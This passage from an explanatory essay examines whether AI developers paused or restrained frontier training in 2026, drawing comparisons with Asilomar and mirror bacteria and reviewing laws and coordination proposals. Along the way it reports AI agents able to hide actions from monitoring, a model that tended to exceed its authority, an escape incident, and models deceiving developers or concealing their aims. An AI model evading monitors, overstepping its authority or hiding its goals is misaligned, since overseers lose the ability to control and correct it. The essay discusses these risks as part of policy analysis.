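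The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore learned that the pause was over three weeks late, and they still could not check whether it had achieved its purpose.

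OpenAI intervened at an earlier stage with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had already developed a tendency to exceed its authority, but OpenAI found this in tests and withheld the model from the public. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

The clearest case of a developer acting first is Anthropic's decision to move the start of pre-training from November to January to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that the decision was not prompted by a security incident or a credible worry that one had occurred. Anthropic reassigned more than 100 people to safety and security work, and says it fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. It also introduced a 14-day wait before staff can use a newly trained model for research on more capable ones.

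This example also has limits. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Meanwhile, Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November.

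The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. The company's share price rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after it listed its shares, according to the longer Chinese version, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A broker also recommended the shares that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. A longer delay might alarm them, because it could affect the business in the second half of 2027.

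### Two readings of the year

One reading is that developers do stop when someone shows them danger. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic made five decisions to pause training or to withhold or delay a model. They did so in a close race, with no law requiring it, and OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The last of the five decisions followed no incident, which suggests that the companies were learning to act earlier. The pauses were short, but the incidents had also done limited damage, so on this view it is reasonable to expect a worse warning to bring a longer stop.

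The decisions may instead show that developers stop only after something has gone wrong, and then only briefly. Three of the five followed break-ins or an escape, and the companies themselves decided when they had done enough to resume. Anthropic had also removed the commitment that would have made a pause mandatory. Staff at the companies seem to share some of this doubt. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

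The length of the pauses matters because many safeguards take far longer to prepare. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 20 experts from several countries. The experts said that before AI agents automate most of a developer's research, the developer should understand every safety-critical detail of how it trains and tests its systems. It should also be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting their own training runs. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation.

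Clymer and colleagues set their threshold at the point where a company would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic may have reached it in 2026. If its staff are right that Claude makes them four times as productive, the company would lose about three-quarters of its output without Claude. If the gain is only twofold, it would lose about half, which is close to the threshold. A company that began preparing when Clymer and colleagues published their recommendations would not finish until 2027 at the earliest.

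Both readings fit the events, but their consequences depend on the condition. A system with too much access tends to cause small accidents, as in the break-ins of 2026, and a company can often correct the access in days. Developers who react only to accidents may therefore still block this condition in time. A system that conceals its aims well causes no accident until it acts, so developers who wait for one will respond too late. The record of 2026 therefore supports premise 5 much better for access than for hidden aims.

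### Two cases of restraint in biology

Scientists have sometimes paused research before any harm occurred. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people, although nobody was known to have fallen ill from such an experiment.

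In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with limits. Researchers could do most experiments if they matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but were to put off the most dangerous ones. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and others were biological, such as using bacterial strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. These strains are a good example of an early design choice, because they limited what an escaped organism could do even if nobody noticed the escape. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence suggested the danger was smaller than feared.

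Several things made this restraint possible. The field was small, and many of its members knew one another. Most of the work depended on public money, which funders could withhold from anyone who broke the rules. There was no large industry yet, so a pause of a few months meant giving up little. The limits also let most researchers get back to work.

Few of these conditions hold for frontier AI. Private investors pay for most of the work, and a company that delays for months can lose its lead. A capable AI system might look for ways around the limits built into it, which weakened bacteria do not do. AI developers may also need stronger precautions with each new model, whereas biologists could relax theirs as they learned more.

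The call not to create mirror bacteria is more recent. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same versions. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep other bacteria in check might not affect it. They thought building one was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell.

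This case seems to fit the stages argument better, because the scientists identified a danger years ahead and proposed stopping at an intermediate step. But they gave up little by stopping, since mirror bacteria had no customers and researchers could still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. The limit was also fairly clear, although the scientists have since disagreed about how early to stop, for instance whether anyone should build mirror versions of the machinery that makes proteins.

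In AI, each step towards superintelligence produces something people will pay for, and no sharp boundary separates the last safe model from the next. The closest equivalent to a mirror bacterium may be an AI system that builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei calls this dangerous and ill-advised for any company, and says current models cannot yet do it. Giving up such a system would be a far greater sacrifice than giving up mirror bacteria, though, because automated research could put one company well ahead of the rest.

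### What the law requires in advance

Legal duties can reduce how much a developer must trust its rivals before it restrains itself, because it knows they face the same rules. The table lists the main duties that three laws place on the largest developers.

| Law | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act | Test the most powerful general models, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models, and report serious incidents | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
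| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Some of these duties directly concern deception. California counts it as a critical incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. These rules could give people outside the company early warning, but only if the company detects the deception.

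None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before training a model, or prescribes any of the design choices examined earlier, such as keeping reasoning in readable text, so developers largely choose their own safeguards. California's fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the value of a few weeks' lead over competitors. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. These penalties are a stronger deterrent, but the Commission has had the power to impose them only since August 2026.

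### Proposals for agreed limits

Companies can also try to agree on limits among themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that they could discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. Within a week, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that companies harm consumers by agreeing to progress more slowly than they would under competition. Whatever its merits, the case shows that a joint pause carries a legal risk that one company's pause does not.

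The White House accord avoids this problem by having companies promise internal controls instead of slower progress. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits. The accord, whose six signatories are all American, is one page long and has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the White House and the companies set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to set minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by the end of January. If they keep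 to these dates, they will have responded to the summer's incidents with precautions within about six months.

Amodei now wants compulsory rules. In his November essay, he proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with employee-level access, and let regulators block dangerous training or releases. The rules would also bar anyone from using a much more capable model to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work.

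The waiting period addresses the accelerating loop described earlier. Suppose the first generation of models takes four months to build the next, and each later generation takes a fifth less time than the one before. Ten generations then take about 18 months. If each also had to wait 60 days, and no other progress happened in the meantime, they would take about 38 months. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, they would take about 22. Either wait also sets a minimum time for each generation, so an unlimited number could no longer fit into 20 months. In practice, companies would use the time to work with older models, and might release many small improvements to stay below whatever counts as "much more capable".

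OpenAI proposes limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Companies would have to prove their safeguards at one level of capability before moving to the next, and would first have to show that people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. UA.News reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that laboratories calculate this measure differently, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI does not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

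David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that small ones cannot. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier developers, which answers part of this objection, but he leaves a regulator to decide which developers qualify. Eleven weeks after his first essay, Congress had passed none of these rules.

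An American law would still leave developers in other countries free to continue. Scher and colleagues therefore propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Inspectors would track AI chips and have access to any site with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, because they let developers train more capable AI with the same amount of computing.

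These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much computing as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models, but would give up the benefits of more capable ones, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks, along with some risk of strengthening authoritarian governments, because they think developers are not on course to solve alignment in time. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but warn that waiting for it could make the agreement unworkable, because inspectors can find large training runs only while those runs need thousands of specialised chips.
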